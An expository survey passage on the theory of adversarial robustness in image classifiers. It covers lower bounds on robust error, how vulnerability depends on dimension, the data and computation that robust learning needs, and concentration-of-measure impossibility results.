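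*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) extended the lower bound to more general attacks. It treats two images as conflicting if they are within one attack budget of each other, instead of two, so its bound is valid but can be lower than the true minimum for that budget. Dohmatob also derived a simpler bound for normally distributed classes, which rises towards 50% as the budget grows, and attributed this to high-dimensional geometry. But adding pixels only weakens the simpler bound. With 3,072 pixels and σ = 0.25, it is trivial until the budget exceeds the whole brightness range, whereas the exact formula reaches 50% as soon as δ exceeds the largest signal in any pixel.

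Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, extended the exact calculation to more than two classes. Suppose a cat, a lorry and a ship are equally likely. If the attacker can turn all three into one picture, the lowest error is 2/3. If each pair can meet but there is no picture that all three can reach, a classifier that may answer at random can be right half the time on each, and the lowest error is 1/2. For each picture the attacker might produce, it chooses at random between the two labels still possible. For the image data they studied, Dai and colleagues found that three-way conflicts made no difference until the error exceeded about 40%. (*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends the multi-class bounds to measures that also penalise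 misplaced confidence, such as the cross-entropy used in most training.)

### The lower bounds for image datasets

Researchers have computed these bounds for two standard collections, MNIST, which contains handwritten digits of 28×28 pixels, and CIFAR-10, which contains colour photographs of 32×32 pixels in ten classes. Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) obtained the ℓ∞ results for two classes at a time, using 2,000 training images per class. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) used 5,000 images per class and an ℓ2 budget.

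| Task | Norm | Budget at which the lower bound becomes positive |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3s and 7s | ℓ∞ | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, cats and horses | ℓ∞ | Above 0.2 |
| MNIST, 3s and 7s | ℓ2 | About 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10, cats and horses | ℓ2 | About 4.0 |

A budget of 0.5 per pixel is enough to turn any picture uniform grey, so a positive bound is inevitable at that budget. For the photographs, 0.2 is more than six times the usual budget of 8/255. The usual budget allows ℓ2 changes of up to 1.74, well below 4.0. These figures are plausible given the distances between classes. Dai and colleagues report that the average distance from a CIFAR-10 photograph to the nearest photograph of another class is between 8.2 and 10.9, depending on the first photograph's class, and a conflict requires a budget of half the distance.

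When the bound does become positive, it can rise quickly. For the digits 1, 4 and 7, Dai and colleagues found a minimum error of 0.45% at an ℓ2 budget of 2, 2.6% at 2.5, 11% at 3 and 26% at 3.5. (They also give the minimum for all ten digits at a budget of 2 as zero, which must be a rounded figure, since those ten include the same three.)

Trained classifiers fail at budgets much smaller than those at which the lower bound rises above zero. The logistic regression that got 99% of 3s and 7s wrong did so at a budget of 0.25, where the lower bound for those digits is zero. In the 2019 experiments, adversarial training produced a network that still worked on the same task at budgets of up to 0.4, at least against the attack the researchers used. On photographs of cats and horses, adversarial training failed beyond an ℓ2 budget of about 1.5, although the lower bound stays at zero until about 4.0.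 Dai and colleagues report a similar gap for models with proven robustness. In 2023, the best of these for CIFAR-10 had an error rate of 60% at an ℓ2 budget of 1 and 80% at 2, although the lower bound is zero at both.

A lower bound of zero on a sample is weaker evidence than it seems, because it applies only to the images in that sample. A classifier can achieve zero error on them by memorising them, and may still do badly on new ones. Suppose "cats" and "lorries" both come from the same normal distribution, with 3,072 pixels and a standard deviation of 0.25 per pixel. No classifier can do better than guessing, even without an attack. But two random images from this distribution are typically 19.6 apart in ℓ2 distance, so a sample of a few thousand contains no conflicts until the budget reaches about 9. Below that budget, the computed bound would be zero even though the task is impossible.

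Bhagoji and colleagues confirmed in 2021, using artificial, normally distributed data, that the gap between the bound computed from samples and the true bound widens with dimension. Dohmatob notes that the number of samples needed to estimate the true value can grow exponentially with dimension. More images also raised the computed bounds for real data. At a budget of 3, the minimum error for the digits 1, 4 and 7 rose from 8.8% with 1,000 images per digit to 11% with the full training set.

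The calculations therefore show that conflicts between the training images cannot explain why networks fail at 8/255 on those same images, but they do not prove that a robust classifier exists for all photographs of cats and horses. On three classes of CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues found that a leading variant of adversarial training could not get the error on its own training images much below 60%, at a perturbation size where the lower bound was close to zero.

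### Networks before training

A neural network may behave almost linearly over short distances. The input gradient then takes the place of the weights, and an attack with budget δ raises the loss by about δ times the gradient's ℓ1 norm. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) calculated how large this norm is before training begins.

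Engineers start a network with random weights, usually with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs to each unit, so that signals neither explode nor die out from layer to layer. In a unit connected to d pixels, each weight then has a size of about 1/√d. These sizes add up to about √d, so the effect of the attack grows in proportion to √d. The earlier linear argument predicted growth in proportion to d because it assumed that the average weight size stays the same as pixels are added. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that √d growth also holds for deep networks of many standard designs, almost regardless of how the layers are connected.

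If pixel values are around 0.5, a unit with random weights typically gives a score of about 0.5 or −0.5, whatever the size of the picture. With 3,072 pixel values, the absolute values of the weights add up to about 44, so changing each pixel value by 0.5/44 ≈ 0.011 in the right direction, or about three of the 255 steps in its range, brings the score to zero. For a colour image of 224×224 pixels, less than half a step is enough.

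Other proofs show that nearby adversarial examples also exist for random networks with several layers of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ2 Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Daniely and Shacham proved that for any fixed input, most random networks have an adversarial example a small ℓ2 distance away, provided that each layer is much narrower than the one before. In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021), Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri removed this restriction for networks with a fixed number of layers whose widths do not differ too extremely. They found that the adversarial examples exist because these networks compute functions that are very close to linear.

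These theorems cover most random networks of a given type, but those networks have not been trained to classify images. A random network's scores stay small as the number of pixels grows because its weights are unrelated to the picture. Training can align the weights with the signal, and the typical score can then grow as fast as the effect of the attack, as it does in the example with a signal of 0.05 in every pixel.

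### Networks after training

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested whether training removes the dependence on dimension. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32×32 to 64×64, 128×128 and 256×256 by copying pixels, and trained networks of nearly the same structure at each size. Accuracy on images that had not been attacked was the same at every size. After ordinary training, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to √d, and the larger images were easier to attack.

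Copying pixels doesn't change the lowest robust error, so the data cannot cause this growth. Training could cause it, as a linear classifier shows. Suppose two copies of one pixel start with weights of +1 and −0.9. On unaltered images the copies are equal, so only the sum of the weights, 0.1, affects the score. Gradient descent, the usual training method, therefore changes both weights by the same amount and never removes the difference between them. An attacker who moves the copies in opposite directions can then change the score by 1.9δ, although a single pixel with a weight of 0.1 would allow only 0.1δ. Tanay and Griffin used a training method that penalises large weights, which removes such differences and may explain why their enlarged digits were no easier to attack.

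Adversarial training weakened the dependence on dimension in the networks as well. As Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained against stronger attacks, the gradient grew more slowly with image size, until it no longer depended on √d. Moderate adversarial training barely reduced accuracy, but accuracy began to fall at about the attack strength where the dependence vanished. For a given accuracy, the adversarially trained networks were about equally vulnerable at every image size, as if they had first shrunk the images back to 32×32. The attacks in this experiment were very weak, with a budget of 0.08% of the brightness range, whereas a budget of 8/255 is about 3%.

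Evidence conflicts on how far the linear picture applies to trained networks. In a separate experiment with a budget of 0.5% of the range, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the average gradient size predicted a network's vulnerability almost perfectly, regardless of training method. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version usually lie in different linear regions of a network, and that the network is less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation's basic assumption. The finding rules out exact linearity, but a change to an image can cross many regions without the network's slope changing much overall. The gradient can therefore still be a good guide for very small changes, though it is less reliable at larger budgets.

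Copied pixels contain no new information, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also used real photographs. They took about 80,000 images of 256×256 pixels, sorted into 12 classes, and shrank them to smaller sizes. Under ordinary training, vulnerability again rose with resolution. With adversarial training, however, the full-size photographs allowed a much better combination of accuracy and robustness than the shrunken ones. The extra pixels contained useful detail that adversarial training could exploit.

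## How much data and computation a robust classifier needs

The bounds from the matching problem apply even to a learner who knows the exact distribution of images in each class. A learner who has only a sample also faces estimation error, even if every example is clean. This gives some support to link 2, the idea that a classifier is an estimate made from data.

### When one example is enough

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, compared how many examples a learner needs with and without an attack. Their first model has the two normal classes described earlier, with mean θ for cats, −θ for lorries and noise of standard deviation σ. The length of θ is √d, so a typical coordinate is about 1 in size, and σ can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). The learner does not know θ. It can flip the signs of the lorry images, average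 all the examples and use the result as the weights of a linear classifier.

Suppose there are 10,000 coordinates, each with a signal of 1 or −1, and σ is 5. After a single example, each weight equals the true signal plus noise with a standard deviation of 5. The weights are a very poor estimate of θ, off by an ℓ2 distance of about 500, which is five times the length of θ. Yet the classifier gets fewer than 0.01% of unaltered images wrong. For a new cat, the true signals add about 10,000 to the score, while the noise largely cancels and leaves a standard deviation of about 2,600.

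An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to δ = 0.25, a quarter of the signal, can lower the score by δ‖w‖₁. Errors in the weights do not cancel in this sum. The weights average about 4.1 in absolute value, so the score falls by about 10,200, and the classifier gets about half of the images wrong. A learner who knew θ would lose only 2,500 of the 10,000 and make practically no errors. A robust classifier therefore exists, and the failure is due entirely to errors in the learned weights. Training on four examples halves those errors and brings the error rate under attack below 0.1%.

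With n examples, the noise in each weight is σ/√n, so the attack stops working once n exceeds roughly δ²σ². Since σ² can be as large as a multiple of √d, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to δ²√d. This kind of error corresponds to the sampling term in robust statistics, √(d/n), which more data removes, and not to the contamination term.

Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no other method does much better. Suppose that the coordinates of θ are themselves random draws from a standard normal distribution. After seeing n examples, the learner's best guess at θ is some list z. If n is small compared with σ², every entry of z is small, because the data reveal little about any one coordinate. An attacker can then subtract z from every cat and add it to every lorry. As far as anyone can tell from the examples, altered cats and altered lorries now have the same distribution, so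 on average every classifier is wrong at least half the time. The attack works as long as the largest entry of z is at most δ, which is the case when n is below a constant times

δ²√d / log d.

The attacker needs only the training data, and the same change works against every learning method. This may help explain why Szegedy and colleagues found that changes computed for one network often fooled another.

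The gap grows slowly with dimension. For δ = 0.25 and 3,072 coordinates, δ²√d is only about 3.5, and the theorem's constants could make the guaranteed gap even smaller. The model shows how a shortage of data can cause vulnerability, but we can't use it to estimate how many photographs a robust classifier needs.

### Binary coordinates

In the second model, every coordinate of an image is either +1 or −1. Each class has a fixed pattern of signs, and the two patterns are opposites. Each coordinate matches its class's pattern with a probability slightly above one half. With 10,000 coordinates and a probability of 60%, a classifier trained on one example again has an error rate well below 1%.

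A linear classifier that uses this one example as its weights is fragile. A new image of the same class matches the example in about 52% of coordinates, which gives an average score of 400, and changing each coordinate by 0.04 can reduce that average to zero. Even with the correct pattern as weights, the average score is only 2,000, and a change of 0.2 per coordinate can reduce it to zero. Schmidt and colleagues proved that linear classifiers in this model also need many more examples to be robust.

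But a classifier can first round each coordinate to whichever of +1 and −1 is closer. Rounding undoes every change smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robustness too. The learner still gets 40% of the pattern's signs wrong, but the attacker can no longer exploit those errors. High dimension and a small sample therefore do not always cause vulnerability, because it also depends on which values an unaltered image can take.

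The handwritten digits in MNIST are nearly black and white, so under this model rounding should help. When Schmidt and colleagues put a similar thresholding step at the start of a network, the network needed far fewer training digits to become robust. Even with ordinary training, it came close to the best robust accuracy then known at a perturbation budget of 0.1. The same step made no significant difference on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, as expected for images with many intermediate pixel values.

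### What happened when researchers added data

The theory predicts that more data should raise robust accuracy even where ordinary accuracy is already high. In Schmidt and colleagues' experiments, an adversarially trained network classified the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly under attack, but on new images it reached only 47% robust accuracy, compared with about 87% ordinary accuracy. On SVHN, a dataset of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off with much less training data than robust accuracy did.

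Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) noticed in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that the extra examples do not need labels. In the normal model, a learner can use a few labelled examples to build an accurate but fragile classifier, use that classifier to label a large unlabelled set, and average all the examples, each multiplied by its label (+1 or −1). Some of the new labels are wrong, but the average still points in nearly the right direction, and its noise shrinks as the set grows.

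They applied the same idea to photographs by adding 500,000 unlabelled images to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 55.4% to 62.5%. Ordinary training on the same enlarged set gave 0% robust accuracy, so the extra data helped only with adversarial training. On SVHN, at a budget of 4/255, unlabelled images raised robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0%, and the true labels would have added just 0.4 points.

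Since a failed attack does not prove that an image is safe, Carmon and colleagues also measured certified accuracy, the share of images for which they could guarantee that no permitted change would fool the classifier. At a budget of 2/255, the extra images raised it from 58.6% to 63.8%, but with diminishing returns, as 100,000 extra images gave about half the benefit of 500,000. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that going from 200,000 to 500,000 extra images added 1.83 points, and that small differences in how researchers selected the images also mattered.

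Gains from generated images are harder for the theory to explain. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) trained an image generator on only the original CIFAR-10 training set and added its output to the training data. Robust accuracy reached 66.10%, compared with 57.14% for the best earlier model trained without outside data and 65.87% for the best earlier model trained with it. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a newer generator in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. With their larger network, robust accuracy rose from 65.54% with a million generated images to 70.69% with 50 million, although the networks that received more images also trained for longer.

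| Added data | Test | Robust accuracy before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled photographs (Carmon and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55.4% | 62.5% | 7.1 |
| Unlabelled house numbers (Carmon and colleagues) | SVHN, 4/255 | 75.3% | 86.0% | 10.7 |
| Generated images (Gowal and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.14% | 66.10% | 8.96 |
| Images from a better generator (Wang and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 66.11% | 70.69% | 4.58 |
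| Images from a better generator (Wang and colleagues) | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 34.64% | 42.67% | 8.03 |

A generator trained only on the original 50,000 photographs can add no information about cats and lorries beyond what is in those photographs and the assumptions its designers built in. So the earlier figure of 57% was not the best result possible with that data. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound describes a limit that no method can overcome, whereas much of the gain here came from using the same data better. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) found a further gain from training classifiers to match a generator's internal representations of images, in addition to training on its output.

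### Regression under attack

Schmidt and colleagues assumed a particular shape for each class, but results on regression, where the goal is to predict a number, need weaker assumptions. Peng and Yang (2024), in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*, studied a learner who estimates an unknown function f from noisy observations. An attacker then moves an input x to some x′ within the budget and shows the learner only x′. The learner has to predict f(x), the value at the original input.

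Even a learner who knows f can't do this perfectly, because several different inputs could have become x′. The best prediction is halfway between the highest and lowest values of f at those inputs. In the worst case, it is wrong by half the difference:

½ [highest f(x) − lowest f(x)], over all x that the attacker could move to x′.

If f rises by 3 for each unit of distance and the budget is 0.1, the possible values span 0.6, so the error can be 0.3. Peng and Yang proved that, up to a constant factor, the minimax error under attack is the minimax error without an attack plus the largest error that the attack can cause in this way for any function in the class. The learner can achieve this simply by estimating f as usual and then, at each x′, predicting the midpoint of the estimated values nearby.

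For a classifier, let f be 1 for cats and 0 for lorries, and suppose that no permitted change alters what a picture truly shows. Every original that could have become x′ then has the same label as x′, so the highest and lowest values of f among those originals are equal and the second term is zero. Any remaining error comes from limited data or a poor method, and a learner with perfect knowledge would make no errors. Where a permitted change does alter the true label, the term is ½, and more data cannot remove it.

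The first term depends heavily on dimension. For functions whose slope is bounded, Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, give the average error as the order of

n^(−1/(2+d)) + r,

where r is the longest ℓ2 change the attacker can make. With d = 3,072, going from 50,000 observations to a million lowers the first term by about 0.1%. This is a bound for the hardest functions in a very broad class, and it applies to unaltered inputs too. Since ordinary classifiers learn to label photographs well from 50,000 examples, photographs must be much easier than this worst case, and the bound can't explain why the same classifiers fail under attack.

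The 2025 paper also shows why low ordinary error guarantees little about robustness. An estimate can be correct everywhere except at a huge number of isolated, evenly spaced points. A random input almost never lands on one, so the average error is zero, but an attacker can always reach one by changing the input very slightly. A robust estimate must be accurate throughout the neighbourhood of each input.

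### Four possible causes

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why all known classifiers were vulnerable:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. Finding one takes too much training data.
3. The data are sufficient, but finding one takes too much computation.
4. Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

Their first result is evidence against the second cause. Suppose the learner has a finite list of candidate classifiers, at least one of which is robust. The learner can test every candidate under attack on the training examples and pick the one with the fewest errors. The probability that a candidate with a robust error above 5% makes no errors on n examples is below 0.95ⁿ. Because this probability falls exponentially, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.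 For example, if there are 2^3,072 candidates, one of which makes no errors under attack, about 42,000 examples are enough to rule out every candidate with a robust error above 5%. For Schmidt and colleagues' task, the number of examples needed is proportional to d.

The argument extends to infinite families of distributions if a finite list comes close to all of them. Closeness is measured by a combination of total variation and W∞ distance, similar to the Prokhorov metric. If a neural network with m weights and ℓ layers can approximately generate the images of each class, the number of examples needed is roughly proportional to mℓ. For a generator with ten million weights, that could be far more than 50,000. "Few" therefore means that the number does not grow exponentially with dimension, and a dataset could still be too small.

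Testing 2^3,072 candidates is also impossible in practice. Their second result is a task on which every statistical-query algorithm, a broad type, fails for this kind of reason. The task extends the construction that Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart used for their computational lower bound on robust estimation, from one secret direction to several. Along each direction, the two classes cluster at alternating positions, like the teeth of two combs that do not touch, so someone who knows the directions can separate the classes robustly. As before, many moments of the data, including the average and the variance, match those of a normal distribution, and a statistical-query algorithm needs exponentially many queries to find the directions.

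Bubeck and colleagues then add one coordinate that is 0 for the first class and a tiny number ρ for the second. A linear classifier can use it to label every point correctly, but any attacker with a budget above ρ can erase the difference. Ordinary accuracy is easy to achieve, but this type of algorithm cannot achieve robustness, even though O(d) examples contain enough information. Robust statistics thus supplies a technique for proving that robust classifiers can be hard to find. The technique hides structure from algorithms, and the proof involves no corrupted training data.

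Photographs differ from this task in at least two ways. First, adversarial training achieves about 70% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of size 8/255. It fits the statistical-query description, since it relies on averages over the data, so on the constructed task it could not achieve even slight robustness with a realistic amount of computation. Second, in a small experiment, Gowal and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the training images of each class and drew a million extremely blurry samples from it. Adding these samples raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points. In the constructed task, such samples would contain no robust information about the label, because the two classes have the same averages and variances apart from the one fragile coordinate.

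A weaker version of the idea could still be true of images, with some robust features easy to find and others hard. Bubeck and colleagues call the extension to natural distributions the most important open question, and note that there is no agreement on what a natural distribution of images is.

### The law of robustness

Another possible limit is the size of the network. Bubeck and Sellke proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) that fitting noisy data smoothly takes many more parameters than merely fitting them. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope of a function between any two inputs. If a function from a family with p parameters fits n examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise in the labels should allow, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

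√(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. About n parameters are typically enough to fit n points somehow, but keeping the slope bounded takes about nd. For the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a strong form of concentration of measure. When the inputs satisfy it, the values of a function with Lipschitz constant L at almost all random inputs lie within about L/√d of each other. The probability that a given function of this kind fits random errors in the labels is therefore roughly e^(−nd/L²), ignoring constants. A family with p parameters effectively contains about eᵖ different functions, so p must be at least about nd/L² for one of them to fit the errors.

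The theorem bounds the Lipschitz constant, which does not directly determine robust accuracy. A function with a large Lipschitz constant is steep somewhere, but that may be far from any photograph or where the score is too high for a small change to matter. A large network also need not be smooth, because the theorem gives a necessary number of parameters, not a sufficient one. The theorem applies only to functions that fit the noise. If 5% of the training labels are wrong, a classifier that ignores the wrong ones can be smooth with far fewer parameters, and more accurate. In the model with two normally distributed classes, a linear classifier with d parameters can be robust however many examples there are.

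The explicit constants are also very small. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) proves a version with a factor of 1/512 in front. For a network with ten million parameters trained on CIFAR-10, the resulting lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is less than 0.01, when inputs are scaled so that two random ones are about 1.4 apart. Giving two such inputs the labels +1 and −1 already requires a slope of about 1.4. The formula can therefore be used to estimate how the required size grows, but not to draw conclusions about any particular network.

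Later work has relaxed the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) derives bounds for inputs that do not satisfy isoperimetry. *Four Extensions* covers mixtures of dissimilar groups, functions with several outputs (such as one score per label), and examples that depend on one another (such as successive frames of a video).

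## Impossibility results from high-dimensional geometry

The strongest argument for link 4, the claim that small changes must be enough to fool a classifier in high dimension, also uses isoperimetry, the property behind the law of robustness. In many high-dimensional distributions, almost all points lie close to any region whose probability is not negligible, a phenomenon called concentration of measure. If that region consists of a classifier's errors, almost every input has an error nearby. The argument does not involve contaminated data or estimation.

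### Why a rare region is close to most points

Suppose the inputs follow a multidimensional normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and a classifier is wrong whenever the first coordinate is above 2.33σ, which happens for 1% of inputs. Half of all inputs have a positive first coordinate, and an attacker can push any of these into the error region by raising that coordinate by at most 2.33σ. The other coordinates do not affect this distance, so it is the same in 3 dimensions as in 3,072.

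This error region is a half-space, which means everything on one side of a flat boundary. Errors can form other shapes, but none keeps them further from the rest of the inputs. According to the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which mathematicians proved in the 1970s, a half-space has the fewest points within any given distance of it, among all regions of the same probability. If a region has probability μ, the share of points within distance r of it is therefore at least

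Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ),

where Φ is the standard normal probability and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For μ = 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33. A distance of 2.33σ therefore reaches at least half of all points, and 4.65σ reaches at least 99%.

Dimension matters because the length of a typical point, σ√d, grows with the dimension d. In 3 dimensions it is 1.7σ, which is less than the distance to the error region. In 3,072 dimensions it is 55σ, about 24 times that distance.

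### Errors in noisy images

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) applies this inequality to photographs. Adding independent normal noise to every value of a photograph produces copies that follow a normal distribution centred on the original. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 0.1 and a classifier mislabels 1% of the noisy copies of a 32×32 colour image. At least half of the copies are then within 0.23 of a mislabelled image, although the noise typically has a length of 5.54. A change of length 0.23, spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, shifts each value by about one of the 255 brightness steps. Ford and colleagues assume that neither the noise nor the attack changes the true label, which is reasonable as long as people can still recognise the picture.

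The inequality applies to the noisy copies, not to the clean photograph at their centre. In principle, the errors could be exactly the 1% of copies farthest from the photograph. The photograph would then be about 5.7 from the nearest error, even though half of the copies would be within 0.17 of one. For a linear classifier, however, the errors form a half-space, and the photograph is exactly 0.23 from it.

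Ford and colleagues therefore tested how closely neural networks follow the linear case. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network mislabelled 1% of copies, and then used a standard attack to search for the nearest error. They did this for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Most images were close to the linear prediction. In one example from ImageNet, a network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle" at a noise level of 0.08. The linear formula predicts such an error at a distance of 0.25, and the attack found one at 0.19. (When the attack could aim for any wrong label, it found an error at 0.024.)

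One exception was an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits, which withstood small attacks better than an ordinary network but did no better on noisy digits. The set of inputs it misclassified did not resemble a half-space, so clean digits could be far from any misclassified input even though noisy digits were not.

Given these results, the question for photographs becomes why networks mislabel noisy images. Training on noisy images does not eliminate these errors. At a noise level of 0.15, a network trained this way labelled 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. The required error rate is also very low. For at least half of the noisy copies to be more than 0.5 from any error at a noise level of 0.1, a classifier must mislabel fewer than about 3 in 10 million of them (Φ(−5)).

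### Theorems that start from an existing error

Dohmatob separates results that derive adversarial examples from a classifier's test error from results that hold for every classifier. The argument about noise needs an error to start from, and so does a theorem by Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. In their task, each input lies on one of two concentric spheres, with radius 1 or 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which. Each coordinate of a random point on the inner sphere in n dimensions is roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√n. If the classifier is right on a share p of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

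Φ⁻¹(p)/√n.

In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10, while two random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart. The distance grows slowly as errors become rarer, reaching 0.23 for one error in 10 million and about 0.4 for one in 10²⁰. One of their networks made no errors on 20 million random points, yet an attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18. The attack kept each point on its own sphere, so the true label could not change.

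A perfect classifier for this task exists, and the theorem does not apply to it. This classifier checks whether a point is more than 1.15 from the centre, and it withstands every change shorter than 0.15. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simple network whose boundary is always an ellipsoid. With 50 million training points, the network learned a boundary that lies entirely between the spheres. With one million, more than 300 of the ellipsoid's 500 axes had the wrong length, and the network had adversarial examples even though it made no errors on 20 million random points.

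*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that solves the task almost perfectly, even under attack, with a modest amount of data. In high dimension, two random points on a sphere of radius r are almost exactly r√2 apart. If the method links every pair of points separated by at most slightly more than √2, nearly all points on the inner sphere become linked to one another, while those on the outer sphere stay isolated. A small change to a test point does not affect its links. High dimension helps this method, although it makes the same task very hard for standard networks. Zhao also presents the sphere theorem and concludes that it probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

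*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument to any distribution with concentration of measure. Its concentration function α(b) is the largest share of points that can lie further than b from a region containing at least half the probability. If a classifier's error rate is above α(b), an attacker who can move each input by a distance of up to b can move more than half of all inputs to points the classifier gets wrong.

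The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the attacker succeeds on at most half of the inputs. Then at least half are safe, meaning that they are further than b from any error. By the definition of α, all but a share α(b) of inputs lie within b of a safe input. The errors have a larger share than α(b), so at least one error lies within b of a safe input, which contradicts the definition of safe. With a further budget b₂, the attacker can succeed on all but a share α(b₂) of inputs.

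This theorem covers spheres, normal distributions and the uniform distribution on a cube. It also covers any distribution with independent coordinates, if the attacker is limited in how many coordinates they may change. With 3,072 independent coordinates and an error rate of 1%, changing 169 coordinates (5.5%) is enough to reach an error from 99% of inputs. With 150,528 coordinates, changing 1,178 (0.8%) is enough. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are far from independent, so these figures do not apply to real images.

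Mahloujifar and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the classifier gets the altered input's true label wrong. A perfect classifier is therefore safe by definition, even if the attack changes the input's true label.

They also applied concentration of measure to training data, treating each training example as one coordinate. Suppose a random training set of 50,000 examples has a 1% chance of making a given learning algorithm mislabel one particular test image. An attacker who sees the whole set can raise that chance to 99% by replacing at most 679 examples (1.4%) with other correctly labelled ones. This is a strong result about corrupted training data, but the relevant dimension is the number of examples, not the number of pixels. The result is consistent with the earlier limit on how much contamination can raise a classifier's average error, because the attacker here targets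 a single image.

### Images from a smooth generator

Other theorems do not require the classifier to already make errors. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that a generator produces each image from a list of d independent standard normal numbers. The generator's steepest slope is L, so two lists at distance t produce images at most Lt apart.

Suppose a classifier divides the pictures into two equally common labels. Each label then corresponds to a region of lists with a probability of one half. By the Gaussian inequality, only 2.3% of all lists can be further than 2 from either region, so at least 95% of lists have one with the other label within a distance of 2. For those pictures, a change of length at most 2L changes the classifier's label. For any number of labels, if none covers more than half of the pictures, the share with a successful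 change of length η or less is at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²)),

which is 83% for η = 2L.

Whether a change of length 2L is small depends on the generator. Here d is the number of random inputs to the generator, not the number of pixels. If the pictures have a typical length of √d and L is 1, the change has length 2, while a typical picture has length 10 for d = 100 and length 100 for d = 10,000. If L is close to √d/2, the change is about as long as the picture, and the theorem has no practical significance.

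Fawzi and colleagues count any change in the classifier's label as a successful attack, so their theorem also applies to perfect classifiers. But the generator can produce the altered picture too, so that picture has a true label. A perfect classifier's answer therefore changes only when the true label changes. They conclude that if human vision withstands small changes, a smooth generator with many random inputs cannot be an accurate model of natural images.

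A continuous generator also can't leave a gap between pictures of cats and pictures of lorries. If someone gradually changes a list of numbers that produces a cat into one that produces a lorry, the picture also changes gradually, passing through intermediate pictures. The theorem allows generators that jump from one kind of picture to another, but for those it gives no guarantee about changes smaller than the jump.

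An attacker may also produce pictures that the generator never would. Fawzi and colleagues show that this at most halves the robustness a classifier can achieve. They modify the classifier so that it first replaces each picture with the nearest one the generator can produce. If an attacker changes a generated picture by a distance r, the replacement is at most r from the altered picture, because the original is that close, and so at most 2r from the original. If the unmodified classifier withstands changes of up to 2r among generated pictures, the modified one therefore withstands all changes of up to r.

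Another of their theorems may help explain why changes computed for one network often fool others. If two classifiers disagree on at most 1% of pictures, and no label covers more than 49%, then at least 81% of pictures have a single change of length 2L or less that alters both classifiers' answers.

### The unit cube

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, made weaker assumptions about the data. They treat an image as a point in a cube whose coordinates all run from 0 to 1. A class can have any distribution in the cube whose density never exceeds some peak U. A class spread evenly over the whole cube has U = 1, and one spread evenly over a tenth of it has U = 10. If a classifier assigns the class's label to at most half of the cube, then a random image from the class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance ε with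 a probability of at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

(The paper's simplified formula has 2π instead of π in the exponent, but its more exact version gives π.) The proof carries the Gaussian inequality over to the cube:

1. Applying Φ to each coordinate turns a standard normal distribution into a uniform distribution on the cube. The slope of Φ is never more than 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so this step shrinks every distance to at most 0.4 times its original length.
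2. The other labels fill at least half of the cube. By the Gaussian inequality, the points within ε of them fill at least Φ(ε√(2π)) of it.
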